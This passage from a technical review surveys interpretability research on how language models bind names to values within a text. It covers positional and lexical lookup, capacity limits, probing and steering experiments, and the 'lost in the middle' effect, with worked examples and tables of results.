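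A more serious limit is that the formula describes patched runs in which the researchers had deliberately made the signals conflict. *P*, *L* and *R* coincide in only 20 of the grid's 8,000 combinations, but they always coincide in ordinary text with distinct names and values. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made position agree with the lexical mechanism, or with the reflexive one, gemma-2-2b-it consistently chose the group on which they agreed. Unpatched accuracy stayed above 98% as the lists grew, so the study contains few natural errors to fit a formula to. Using this formula to explain such errors means assuming that the same terms, with some of them weakened, also apply when a model makes errors without patching.

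### The formula at work on twenty amounts

Suppose 20 people each have a different number of apples, Ben is listed tenth, and the question is how many he has. Let the positional weight be 30 and the spread 3. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from a fitted model.

A bell curve with a spread of 3 has a height of 1/(3√(2π)), or about 0.133, at its centre. Multiplying this by 30 gives Ben's group a score of 3.99. The groups on either side score 3.77. After the softmax, Ben's amount gets about 23% of the probability, more than any other amount but far too little for a reliable answer.

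Ben's group now gets a lexical boost of 5, because the vector at his amount contains his name. This raises his score to 8.99. Since *e*⁵ is about 148, the boost multiplies the odds of his amount against the others by about 148, and its probability rises to about 98%.

| Group | Positional score | Probability, position alone | Probability with a lexical boost of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th (Ben) | 3.99 | 22.6% | 97.7% |
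| 9th and 11th, each | 3.77 | 18.2% | 0.5% |
| 8th and 12th, each | 3.19 | 10.2% | 0.3% |
| 7th and 13th, each | 2.42 | 4.7% | 0.1% |
| The other 13 together | 1.64 or less | 11.3% | 0.3% |

The boost changes how often the model would be wrong, but not how its errors would be distributed among the other people's amounts. With or without it, the amounts of Ben's two immediate neighbours receive 47% of the probability on wrong amounts, and those of the four people within two places of him receive 73%. So if the mixture explains natural binding errors, a weak lexical signal should produce more of the errors that the positional account already predicts, in which the model gives an amount from a nearby group.

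The calculation would be the same for the question "Who has 25?", except that the boost would have to come from the reflexive mechanism. Neither boost would matter much for someone at the start of the list, because a spread of 1 makes the bell curve three times as tall as a spread of 3, and the positional term alone would then give the first group about 99%.

With the same numbers, if a patch points position to the 10th group and the lexical boost to the 14th, the 14th gets 77% and the 10th only 5%. The sharp lexical signal outweighs the positional one in the middle of the list.

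### Place and name inside attention

Patching the last token shows that place and name both influence the answer, but not how attention combines them. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) examined individual attention heads in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. A head weights each earlier token by comparing two vectors, the query from the current token and the key from the earlier one. (The query vector is different from the query entity, which is a word in the question.) The better the two vectors match, the more weight the earlier token gets.

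The team listed nine objects in nine boxes and asked which box an object was in. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they selected the nine heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time. To find the part of the match that depends on order, they compared boxes whose place matched the queried object's with boxes whose place did not. To find the lexical part, they changed which object the question named and compared the old object's box with the new object's box.

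Order usually took up two or three dimensions of the vectors, and the identity of the object took up nine or ten. One might expect this difference if order is a single scale along which the groups line up, while names need more dimensions to stay distinct.

Lee and colleagues then swapped parts of the keys between the correct box and another box. Swapping only the order part or only the lexical part moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Changes of the same size in random directions had a negligible effect. They also report results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The experiment supports the idea that place and name contribute separately to the same lookup, but it measured attention rather than the final answer and did not look for the reflexive pointer.

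In one printed example, the order part also gives some weight to a wrong box, and the lexical part gives some to a different wrong box. The model can still choose the correct box because it is the only one where both parts match. One example is not enough to establish how errors arise, but it illustrates how a model could answer correctly despite small mistakes in each signal.

### The mix depends on the model's design

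All nine models in the original study use rotary position embeddings in every layer, but many newer models vary the embeddings between layers or leave them out of some layers. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, repeated the patching experiment on 22 open models, using lists of 20 groups. Thirteen of the models have the uniform design and nine have a varied one.

They counted the answers that followed each mechanism and divided the positional count by the sum of the lexical and reflexive counts. The ratio was at least 0.59 in every uniform model and at most 0.53 in every varied model. The positional mechanism was the most common in all the uniform models. In all the varied models, which include Gemma 3, Gemma 4, SmolLM3 and Command R7B, the lexical or the reflexive mechanism was the most common.

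Position accounted for between 22% of these answers, in the smallest Gemma 4, and 65%, in Qwen2.5-72B. But the closest models in the two groups differ little. Their ratios of 0.59 and 0.53 mean that position accounted for 37% and 35% of the answers, so a model's design predicts a tendency rather than a sharp difference. These shares exclude answers that followed none of the three mechanisms.

The 22 models differ in much besides their position embeddings, including size and training data. To isolate the cause, Enouen and Galhotra turned to small models of 665 million parameters that another team had trained with the same settings apart from the design of their attention layers. They tested three versions on the box task:

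| Design | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer attends to the whole text, with rotary embeddings | 17.6% | 56.6% | 1.6% | 0.30 |
| Half the layers attend only to nearby tokens, with rotary embeddings everywhere | 19.4% | 46.6% | 2.1% | 0.40 |
| The same, but without rotary embeddings in the layers that attend to the whole text | 10.0% | 68.6% | 1.4% | 0.14 |

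Removing the rotary embeddings from half the layers reduced the reliance on position, but restricting the other half to nearby tokens did not. After further training on longer texts, the ratio was again about half that of the uniform design (0.13 against 0.26).

Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the third design makes it harder for a model to work out an entity's place in the list. Layers with explicit position information can attend only to nearby text, and layers that can attend to the whole list have to infer position indirectly. Probes gave some support to this. A probe could read the place in the list from the vectors at the 20 answers with 94.8% accuracy in the uniform model and 82.7% in the third design. It could read the name of the object bound to the answer with about 99% accuracy in both. The explanation remains a hypothesis because this evidence comes from probes.

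The mix of mechanisms depends on the task and the position in the list as well as the architecture. In the table, even the small model with uniform rotary embeddings relied mostly on the lexical mechanism, because the box task favours it. No one has measured the mix on arithmetic word problems, and a spread or lexical weight fitted to gemma-2-2b-it may not hold for a newer model.

Richer texts may also need more than these three mechanisms. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) objects that earlier accounts, including this one, treat binding as one-dimensional. In a longer story, one entity can stand in several relations. If Ben has 25 apples and owes Cal 12, his name is linked to both amounts, and the model must also track which relation each amount belongs to. The paper proposes that models arrange this information in a grid, with a cell for each combination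 of entity and relation. Word problems often involve several relations per entity, but the lists behind the three-mechanism account don't test this because each entity in them belongs to a single group.

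## The view that many entities exceed what a model can hold

According to the capacity account, a model can keep only a limited number of bindings distinct, whichever lookup method it uses. It might reliably link Ben to 25 apples in a list of four people but fail with a list of forty.

In one version of this view, models confuse entities because the representations of those entities overlap. Every activation vector has a fixed number of dimensions, so a model may represent Ben and Cal along partly the same directions. A search for Ben would then also partly match Cal, and each additional person would add another partial match.

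Another version says that the bindings share a limited resource. Attention is the obvious candidate, because the weights a head gives to earlier tokens add up to one. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, gives a formula for this dilution. If a head scores Ben's amount above each of *m* other amounts by a margin Δ, and we ignore the rest of the text, Ben's amount receives

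weight = 1 / (1 + *m* · *e*^(−Δ)).

If the correct person's score is 4 higher than everyone else's, softmax gives that person 95% of the weight in a list of four people but only 58% in a list of forty, because the small shares of the other 39 add up.

### The load at which recall halves

Ravulapalli and Chadha set out to measure the limit. They varied the number of entity-task pairs in the list and compared accuracy at each load, *p*(*K*), with the model's own accuracy on a single pair:

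*r*(*K*) = (*p*(*K*) − *b*) / (*p*(1) − *b*)

Here *b* is again the chance level, 0.04 in this test. The half-recall load, K50, is the load at which a smooth curve fitted to *r* falls to one half. At that load, a model that scores 0.96 on one pair has an accuracy of about 0.50, so K50 is a poor guide to how many bindings a model can handle reliably.

Ravulapalli and Chadha measured these curves in twelve models with up to 3 billion parameters, at loads of up to 64 pairs. One model never fell to half. For the other eleven, K50 grew with the number of parameters *N*:

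K50 = *c* · *N*^0.82

Doubling the size of a model multiplies its expected K50 by about 1.8, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 6.6. The fit explains 73% of the variation on a logarithmic scale. The 95% interval for the exponent runs from 0.67 to 1.25, so capacity could grow in direct proportion to size. The eleven models come from only four families. Ravulapalli and Chadha found the relationship after looking at the data, and they say it needs a pre-registered replication.

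The decline is gradual in the fitted curves, which have the form

*r*(*K*) = 1 / (1 + (*K*/K50)^β),

with β between 0.5 and 1.8. Suppose β is 1 and K50 is 36. The model would keep nine tenths of its single-pair performance only up to four pairs. A K50 far above the number of people in a school problem is therefore no guarantee of a right answer, especially when the question needs two amounts.

### Capacity does not simply follow size

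Ravulapalli and Chadha also ran a coarser test on 30 models of up to 12 billion parameters. They recorded the smallest tested load at which accuracy fell below the halfway point, and the test can't measure thresholds above 24.

| Series | Threshold load (model size in billions of parameters) |
|---|---|
| Pythia | 3 (0.41), 4 (1.4), 6 (2.8), 4 (6.9), 4 (12) |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 (0.5), 10 (1.5), 24 (3), 16 (7) |

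Capacity is almost flat across the Pythia series, despite a 29-fold range of sizes. In the Qwen2.5 series it rises steeply, then drops between the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter models. Across all the models tested, those with training recipes from before 2023 have a median threshold of 3, compared with 16 for newer ones. The groups overlap, though. The older OPT-6.7B reaches the maximum of 24, while the newer OLMoE reaches only 6. Among the eleven smaller models with full curves, the training recipe made no detectable difference after controlling for size, but only three of those models were newer.

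Models with the same threshold can also score very differently. OLMo-2-7B has a threshold of 16 both before and after instruction tuning. In *Legible Failures*, which used eight pairs and 64 tokens of filler, the instruction-tuned version scored 0.94 and the original 0.69.

The numbers also depend heavily on the task. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2b-it stayed above 98% with 20 groups, a load that would have put most models past their threshold in Ravulapalli and Chadha's test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used full sentences and instruction-tuned models, and no one has isolated which difference matters. Even within the capacity test, adding pairs lengthens the text and changes the distance between the target and the question. Ravulapalli and Chadha acknowledge this and suggest varying the number of pairs while keeping the text length and the target's position fixed.

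The number of pairs a model can track also depends on its training. A transformer with only 5 million parameters, trained from scratch on this one task, learned to handle about 3.7 pairs. The K50 formula, extended down to that size, predicts 0.14 pairs. The comparison is loose, because the two figures measure different things and a capacity below one pair has no meaning under the definition. But since such a small transformer can learn to bind several pairs, the threshold of 4 in a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model is unlikely to be a limit of the architecture.

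Small networks needed many more training steps to learn the task as the number of pairs, *K*, increased. The number of steps grew roughly as *K*^2.6 in one implementation and *K*^2.1 in another, so doubling the number of pairs took roughly four to six times as many steps. These figures exclude networks that never learned the task.

### Two readings of the same filler

Ravulapalli and Chadha put 256 tokens of unrelated filler between the list and the question. The measured effect on capacity depended on which single-pair accuracy they used to set the halfway point. When they used each model's accuracy without filler, the median model's K50 fell to 0.535 of its original value, or about half. When they used accuracy with filler, it fell only to 0.963.

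An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a model scores 0.96 on one pair, where chance is 0.04. As the list grows, its accuracy above chance falls to two thirds of the single-pair level at 10 pairs and to half at 20. Filler then lowers single-pair accuracy to 0.73 and reduces accuracy above chance by the same proportion at every list length. If the halfway point is measured from 0.73, the model still reaches it at 20 pairs. If it is measured from the original 0.96, the halfway point is an accuracy of 0.50, which the model now reaches at 10 pairs.

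In this example, filler makes every retrieval less reliable but doesn't make extra pairs any more harmful. Ravulapalli and Chadha's measurements are compatible with this explanation, though the researchers don't claim it is the only cause. The drop in reliability matters to anyone who needs correct answers. For the capacity account, it matters more whether filler makes extra pairs more harmful. Filler adds no bindings, so a limit on the number of bindings would not explain why it damages the recall of a single pair.

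A model's robustness to filler also seems to be separate from its capacity. With eight pairs and no filler, eight models scored between 0.27 and 0.96. With 256 tokens of filler, they all scored between 0.10 and 0.31, and the models with higher capacity were not consistently more robust.

### Do the representations overlap?

Ravulapalli and Chadha looked for overlap by comparing the vectors at the entity names in each list. Across 29 models, the threshold load was higher in models whose vectors spread over more directions (a correlation of 0.64) and lower in models where pairs of vectors aligned more closely (−0.52).

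This is weak support for the overlap hypothesis. The 29 models belong to ten families, so they are far from independent. The name also comes before its value in each pair, so the vectors show how well the model separates names but don't show whether it binds them to the right values. Ravulapalli and Chadha no longer have the script that produced these measurements and can't confirm which tokens it used. In newer measurements on eight models, they removed the part of each vector that reflects list position. The average squared cosine between names was then between 0.006 and 0.009, where 0 means the vectors are at right angles and 1 means they are parallel. By that measure, different names hardly overlap. Adding overlap to list position also barely improved predictions of individual errors.

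Models that answer questions about pictures provide better evidence. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) reports very high accuracy for scenes with up to about five objects and a sharp drop beyond that. Accuracy was also lowest when features varied least between objects, in scenes designed to cause the most interference. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) traces binding errors in Qwen2.5-VL-7B to partly overlapping representations. If a model represents a red square as "red" plus "square", a red circle in the same picture shares part of that representation, so the model can attend to the circle when it should attend to the square. A separate code for every combination of features would avoid the problem.

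*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) found that the similarity between concept vectors correlated strongly with accuracy (above 0.83 in absolute value) in three models. It describes binding errors as a side effect of reusable representations. A code for "red" that works for any object also makes red objects easier to confuse. Binding IDs are similarly reusable, since one tag can serve many kinds of list. But these results may not carry over to text, because a sentence about Ben has its own tokens, while objects in a picture are not separated as neatly.

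### Finding the right item and misreading it

For text, the most direct evidence of interference comes from the N-back task, a test of working memory. A model reads a series of letters and decides whether each one matches the letter *N* places earlier. A larger *N* increases the memory load. The task links letters to positions and involves no people or amounts, so it differs somewhat from the apple problem.

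*Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026; also cited as *In-Context Superposition*) found that a wide range of pretrained models do worse on working-memory tasks as the load grows, even though a two-layer transformer can learn to solve these tasks perfectly. According to Xiong and colleagues, pretrained models mix several items in one representation and must suppress the irrelevant ones to read out the right one, rather than simply copying it from the text. Suppressing information about the items' content improved performance, which suggests that the mixing causes some of the errors.

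These errors could also arise because attention picks out the wrong letter. Gong compared the two explanations in 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. When a model missed a true match, the attention heads most important to the task usually attended to the right letter. They attended elsewhere in 16%, 7% and 8% of misses at *N* = 2, 3 and 4. In many of the remaining misses, the heads' output already favored the wrong answer, while in others it favored the right answer but later layers did not preserve it.

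Most false alarms come from lures, which are letters that match the current one but are near the target position rather than at it. At *N* = 2, the median model reported a match for 79% of lures one place away from the target, compared with 4% of other non-matching letters. In more than 90% of these false alarms, attention favoured a letter next to the target, usually the lure. Gong attributes this to attention heads that search for the letter itself. A probe could still identify 95% of the false alarms as lures, so the models had computed where the repeated letter was but made little use of this in their answers.

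Gong then tried two interventions and measured their effect with *d*′. This score shows how well a model separates matches from non-matches, with 0 meaning chance. Sharpening the attention of the three main heads raised *d*′ by a median of only 0.05. Removing half the information about the identity of every earlier letter except the target raised it by 0.60, and helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and load. Removing an equally large set of random directions had no effect. In Qwen2.5-14B at *N* = 3, *d*′ went from 1.60 to 3.38.

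These results suggest that the main limit on this task is interference from the content of other items rather than diluted attention. The second intervention isn't a practical remedy, because the experimenter has to know the target in advance. But it shows that the models had not lost the target, since they answered better when the experimenter removed other information.

### Poor recall does not mean a lost value

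The main objection to reading K50 as a storage limit is that a single score can't separate retention (*s*) from access (*a*) in the recall formula. Ravulapalli and Chadha show that a curve of scores at different loads can't separate them either.

Let *s* and *a* both vary with the load, and write

*u*(*K*) = (*p*(*K*) − *b*) / (1 − *b*).

A model with *s* = *u*(*K*) and *a* = 1 retains fewer values as the list grows but can access every value it retains. If instead *s* = 1 and *a* = *u*(*K*), the model retains every value but can access fewer of them as the list grows. Both models have the same accuracy at every load, so testing accuracy at 10, 30 and 60 pairs can't distinguish them.

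The design of a transformer gives some reason to favour the second model. Because attention runs only backwards, adding thirty people after Ben doesn't change the vector at his 25. The added people therefore can't erase a link the model has stored there, but they can compete with Ben when the model searches the list. People listed before Ben, however, can affect how the model encodes his place or his amount.

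Recurrent models don't have this protection, because they carry forward a state of fixed size and update it as they read, instead of keeping a vector for every token. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) studied retrieval in one such model, Mamba, by training probes on the state after the model had read past the target. The target was harder to decode in the version of the task on which the model was less accurate. The paper concludes that the failure is in how the model updates its state, not in how it reads out the answer. The idea of an ordinary storage limit fits Mamba much better than it fits a transformer.

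### Right bindings behind wrong answers

*Legible Failures* tested whether transformers still retained values in the runs they got wrong. The researchers trained a probe to read the correct task from the vector at the last token of the prompt, chose the best layer on a second set of trials, and tested the probe on a third. They did this for 16 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters.

Two of the models made too few errors to analyse. Across the other 14, the probe was right on the model's wrong trials more often than the baseline of 0.125, by 0.196 on average (95% interval 0.101 to 0.296). The margin varied widely between models. The probe was right on 65% of OPT-1.3B's errors but did worse than the baseline on those of Pythia-410M and Qwen2.5-0.5B.

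A probe might score well by detecting the most recent task or some other feature of the list. To test for this, the researchers kept each list fixed and changed only the entity in the question. The probe's answer changed with the question, exceeding the baseline by 0.371 on average, so the probe was detecting information specific to that entity.

The average still leaves most errors unexplained. If the probe always succeeds when the right binding is readable and otherwise picks one of the eight tasks at random, an accuracy of 0.321 implies that the binding was readable in about 22% of the errors. In those cases the correct value had already reached the end of the prompt, so the model had completed the search and went wrong afterwards. For the other 78%, the results don't distinguish a missing link from a failed search, because the probe was never applied to the vectors in the list.

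A follow-up, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), makes the finding less surprising. It compared probes with decoders that used only the scores a model gives to the candidate answers. On a sample of errors from late in training, the comparison did not support the idea that the final internal state held more information than those scores. The right answer may often have been a close runner-up in the scores. The model would still have failed to select a value it had retained, but that value would have been detectable from its output.

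### Steering toward the decoded binding

The researchers behind *Legible Failures* also tested whether the decoded answer could correct the model. For each possible task, they averaged the vectors from training trials in which that task was the correct answer. When the probe and the model disagreed, they pushed the vector at the last token away from the average for the model's answer and toward the average for the probe's:

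*h*′ = *h* + 0.5 · ‖*h*‖ · *u*

Here *h* is the original vector, ‖*h*‖ is its length, and *u* is a vector of length 1 pointing from the first average to the second. The procedure changed nothing when the probe and the model agreed. The probe was trained on labelled trials, but the procedure did not use the correct answer to the trial it was meant to repair.

The test used six pairs and 256 tokens of code-like filler. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 0.168 on average, with a 95% interval from 0.066 to 0.280.

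| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share of errors repaired if given the correct target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.323 | 0.752 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.323 | 0.693 | 0.88 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.487 | 0.760 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.472 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.320 | 0.415 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.247 | 0.287 | 0.18 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 0.887 | 0.907 | 1.00 |
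| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.890 | 0.897 | 1.00 |

Three controls help to interpret these gains. A push of the same size in a random direction repaired between 2% and 18% of errors, so disturbing the model isn't enough to produce these gains. Replacing the probe's answer with the correct one shows how much a push at that layer could achieve with a perfect probe (last column of the table). A push toward the correct answer at the very end of the network repaired at least 99% of errors, as expected if the code works.

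The weak repairs have different causes. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, even the correct target repaired only 18% of errors, so the vector at that layer has little control over the answer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correct target worked well, which suggests that the probe was the problem. The push also made 36% of that model's correct answers wrong. The last two models in the table made few errors to begin with. In a separate run on four non-Pythia models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, steering at a fixed layer repaired at most 19% of errors, and the correct target repaired only 13% to 38%.

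Restating the decoded binding in the prompt, just before the question, also helped. Accuracy rose by 0.205 on average across six models, and by 0.407 in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, in which the probe was right on only 14% of the same model's errors. The researchers did not keep the records of individual trials that might explain the difference.

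The capacity study and *Legible Failures* are preprints from one group at a company called Efficient Computation, and both rely on small or older open models. *Legible Failures* also provides little evidence about the most accurate models, because they made too few errors to measure. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap between what a model represents and what it outputs. When a prompt contained competing variables and the model gave the wrong value, a probe on the final layer recovered the right one 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance.

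### Two bindings on one token

A model can also fail to use a binding because it stored the binding in the wrong place for the question. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with a trait such as patience or bravery. Using probes, they found that the tokens describing one character also contain the previous character's trait. The model represents the two traits along different directions, which they call the current-entity and prior-entity slots. Traits from further back were harder to read, except the first character's.

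Patching and steering experiments showed that the model uses the prior-entity slot for some questions. If a list reads "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", the tokens about Bob help the model answer who came after Alice, or whether two neighbours have opposite traits. But the model relied on Alice's own tokens to answer whether anyone was tall and which character was tall. Bogdan and Lindsey found that changing Alice's trait in Bob's tokens hardly affected the first answer and did not affect the second.

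This usually does no harm, because the model can go back to Alice's tokens for her trait. Bogdan and Lindsey therefore devised sentences that leave no such alternative:

*Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks.*

A model has to link Bob to "drinks" to answer what he prepares. But each object belongs to two people, and both verbs come before it, which makes the model more likely to put two bindings on one token. A model that encodes only one binding per object and guesses the rest would score 75%.

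Qwen3-32B scored barely above the 50% expected by chance. Much larger models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, also struggled. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the newest models tested, succeeded most consistently.

In one control, four separate sentences stated the same facts ("Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food."), and most models were almost perfect. In another, the object came first ("Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob"), which lets a model put each binding on a different name. Models did much better on this version than on the original, though every version states four facts, so the difficulty depends on where the bindings fall. A limit on how many bindings a model can put on one token would predict this difference, but a limit on how many it can hold overall would not.

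The successful models are closed, so Bogdan and Lindsey could not examine how they succeed. They might combine each person and verb into a single code, keep them in separate slots on the same token, or spread the two bindings over neighbouring tokens. The test also required an immediate answer, whereas a model that writes out its reasoning can first rewrite the sentence as two simpler ones, which gives each binding its own token.

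## Why entities in the middle are retrieved less reliably

A limit on the number of bindings would explain why recall falls as a list grows, but not why it is worse at some positions than at others. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that position loses most of its influence in the middle of a list of 20 groups. Even so, accuracy stays above 98% as the number of groups grows, according to the slides for their ICLR 2026 talk. Ravulapalli and Chadha, by contrast, found large losses with only eight pairs.

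### A weak positional signal with right answers

The evidence for the drop in reliance on position comes from patched runs, where the three mechanisms point to different entities. In ordinary text they point to the same entity, so an imprecise positional signal does little harm as long as the lexical or reflexive signal is precise.

In the earlier illustrative example of 20 people with apples, Ben is tenth in the list. The model gives his amount a probability of 23% with no lexical boost, 44% with a boost of 1, 85% with a boost of 3, and 98% with a boost of 5. It retrieves the first person's amount reliably without a boost. So if the lexical signal weakens across the whole list, accuracy falls mainly in the middle.

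An average of 98% could also hide a small dip. If the questions covered all 20 groups equally and all the errors were about the middle ten, accuracy on those ten would be 96%.

The larger gap is between the two studies, which differ in almost every respect:

| | Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Ravulapalli and Chadha |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Nine instruction-tuned models, 2 to 72 billion parameters | 30 models of up to 12 billion parameters, 18 with training recipes from before 2023 |
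| Form of a group | A clause, such as "the toy is in box B" | A name, a colon and a task |
| Load | 3 to 20 groups | Up to 64 pairs |
| Filler | None in the main experiments | Up to 256 tokens between the list and the question |
| Accuracy | Above 98% | With eight pairs, 0.27 to 0.96 without filler and 0.10 to 0.31 with 256 tokens |

Both studies include Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, though only Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the instruction-tuned versions. Both models had high thresholds in the capacity test, so the choice of models probably explains part of the gap. Filler probably explains another part, and the bare format may also matter.

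### Places in the middle are harder to tell apart

To test how distinctly models encode each group's place in a list, Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained probes to read that place from the vectors at the group's own tokens and from the vector at the last token. They did this at every layer, for lists of 5, 10, 15 and 20 groups. The first and last groups were easy to separate, but the middle groups overlapped substantially, and places became harder to distinguish as the number of groups grew.

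Part of that decline comes from the test itself. A probe that chooses among 20 places has more ways to be wrong than one that chooses among five, and a group at either end has only one neighbour. The added groups also give the model more similar marks to tell apart when it reaches the question, though they can't change the vectors of earlier groups, because attention runs only backwards.

Patching gives firmer evidence because it measures what the model uses. The researchers repeated their patching experiment on gemma-2-2b-it and qwen2.5-7b-it with every number of groups from 3 to 20. Position remained effective for the first and last groups throughout, but it became less effective for the middle groups as the number of groups grew.

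List position can account for much of the variation in a model's vectors even when the model encodes position imprecisely. When Ravulapalli and Chadha measured the vectors at the entity names, the average vector for each slot in the list accounted for at least 98% of the variance in seven of eight models. Most of that variance could come from the difference between the start of the list and the rest, which would leave the vectors for the tenth and eleventh slots close together.

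### The number of groups and the length of the text

Twenty groups also make a longer text than five, so the extra length might be the cause. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded lists of 3 to 19 groups to the length of a 20-group list, using filler sentences that bind nothing, such as "this is a known fact". The results stayed close to those of unpadded lists with the same number of groups, so the number of groups mattered more than the length.

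This control tests only modest lengths, since 20 short clauses are probably a few hundred tokens. In another experiment, the researchers gave gemma-2-2b-it the box task with up to 500 tokens of filler between neighbouring groups, about 10,000 tokens in all. The mix of mechanisms hardly changed even when the text was ten times as long. With more filler than that, the lexical mechanism weakened, and more answers came from the copied place or from groups near it. At 10,000 tokens, positional information had almost vanished from the first half of the list, apart from the first group, but it was stronger in the second half.

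Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this might explain the "lost in the middle" effect, language models' tendency to miss information in the middle of a long text. A group is hard to find if the model locates it only imprecisely and the name no longer compensates. Based on these results, though, models should have the most trouble with groups in the first half of the list, after the first group, rather than those exactly in the middle. This is still a prediction, because the experiment tracked which mechanism controlled the patched answers and did not measure ordinary accuracy.

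### Position predicts errors better than overlap does

Ravulapalli and Chadha tested how well the target's place in the list and the overlap between the vectors at the entity names each predict the errors that models make without patching. They scored each predictor by AUROC, the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen error than to a randomly chosen correct answer. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

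Across seven models, scores using position alone ranged from 0.593 to 0.843. Adding overlap barely changed them, with differences between −0.0005 and +0.0048. This counts against the version of the capacity account that blames overlapping representations, at least for overlap between names.

The fact that place in the list predicts errors is weaker support for the positional mechanism, because this would happen if the model looked up amounts by place, but also if early items received more attention. In the model with the lowest score, place predicted errors only slightly better than chance.

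### Which wrong amount does the model give?

Patching experiments and natural errors also differ on where retrieval fails. In patched runs, the positional signal is strong at both ends of the list and weaker in the middle. In natural errors, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that models recalled early pairs best and that recall did not improve again for the last pairs. They suggest that the 256 tokens of filler before the question may have removed the advantage of recent pairs, but they did not test this separately.

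The wrong answers differ too. In the capacity study, natural errors came from groups next to the target no more often than chance, and in some cases less often. The pair whose entity vector overlapped most with the target's supplied 12% to 19% of wrong answers, against 20% by chance. If natural errors arose like the near misses in the patched runs of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, they should often come from neighbouring groups. In the apple example, Ben's two neighbours account for 47% of the errors on his amount, compared with 11% if the model picked at random among the other 19 people.

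This is the best evidence so far against using the mixture formula to explain ordinary mistakes, but it isn't conclusive because the models, format and filler all differ from those in the patching study. A chance rate of 20% also implies about five wrong pairs to choose from, so the lists were probably short. A model that defaulted to the first pair when its search failed would rarely choose the target's neighbours, even if its positional signal were imprecise. Models do make natural errors near the target in other tests, as with the lures in Gong's letter-matching test, but those letters also matched the current one, which made them unusually likely to cause errors.

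To settle this, researchers would need to study patched answers and natural errors in the same models. They could give lists of 20 distinct names to models that make enough mistakes, ask about every position equally often, and record which group each wrong answer came from. They could also keep the amount of filler constant but place it before the list, between the groups, or just before the question. If recent groups lost their advantage only when the filler came just before the question, filler would explain why that side of the U-shaped curve is missing.

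The same researchers could then fit the mixture formula to patched runs and use it to predict the unpatched errors. Many wrong answers from neighbouring groups would support the formula. An even spread would be consistent with a missing link or a failed search, and a concentration on the first group would suggest a default answer. If the true shares were close to 47% and 11%, a hundred errors about middle groups would be enough to tell them apart. The researchers could also weaken only the lexical signal in ordinary text and check whether errors from neighbours increase.

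### The "lost in the middle" effect

Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that models used information well when it was at the beginning or end of their input and less well when it was in the middle. Later studies disagreed about this effect. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (Veseli, Chibane and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the original work used inputs of up to about 6,000 tokens, while a study with roughly 100,000 tokens could not confirm the effect.

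Veseli and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to how full the context window was, meaning the longest text a model can take in. They tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and placed a short relevant passage at the start, middle or end of unrelated text. The disadvantage for middle passages was strongest when the input filled up to half the window. Beyond that, accuracy at the start fell to the level of the middle or below, and only late passages kept an advantage. This late advantage is the reverse of the early advantage in the capacity study, so a simple rule about distance from the question can't explain both.

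They also paired each retrieval question with a reasoning question that needed the same fact. The models reasoned correctly in 72% to 82% of cases when they had answered the retrieval question correctly, and in 35% to 52% when they had not. After a correct retrieval, the passage's position affected reasoning much less. The answers were only true or false, so some of the correct retrievals must have been lucky guesses. Still, the result suggests that much of the positional weakness in reasoning comes from failing to find the facts.

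Searching for a relevant passage differs somewhat from finding Ben's amount in a list of similar statements, and from finding an item by its position. *The Position Curse* (2026) found that models struggle to locate the last few items of a list when the question refers to them by position. This is compatible with the precise positional signal at the end of a list, because a model can match a mark such as "twentieth" without being able to count back from the end.

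The U-shape has several proposed explanations. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, argues that it exists in a transformer even before training. When tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, early tokens can influence the output through many routes, and the last token has a direct connection to it. In Chowdhury's analysis, the influence of the middle is of order 1/(*H* − 1)!, where *H* is the number of layers, or about 1 in 40 million with 12 layers. Trained models retrieve far more from the middle than this would allow, so the theory describes a starting point that training has to overcome.

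Training can also make models retrieve items in the middle less reliably. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) reports that training on tasks requiring recall over long distances favours early items, while training on tasks that depend mostly on recent text favours late ones. Training on both together produced a U-shape, with better recall of early and late items than of those in the middle.

*Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) also found weaker recall for items in the middle of a sequence in Falcon Mamba 7B, a recurrent model without attention, so attention alone can't explain the pattern. The dip was deeper when every item in the sequence used the same relation, as in a list of people who each have some apples.

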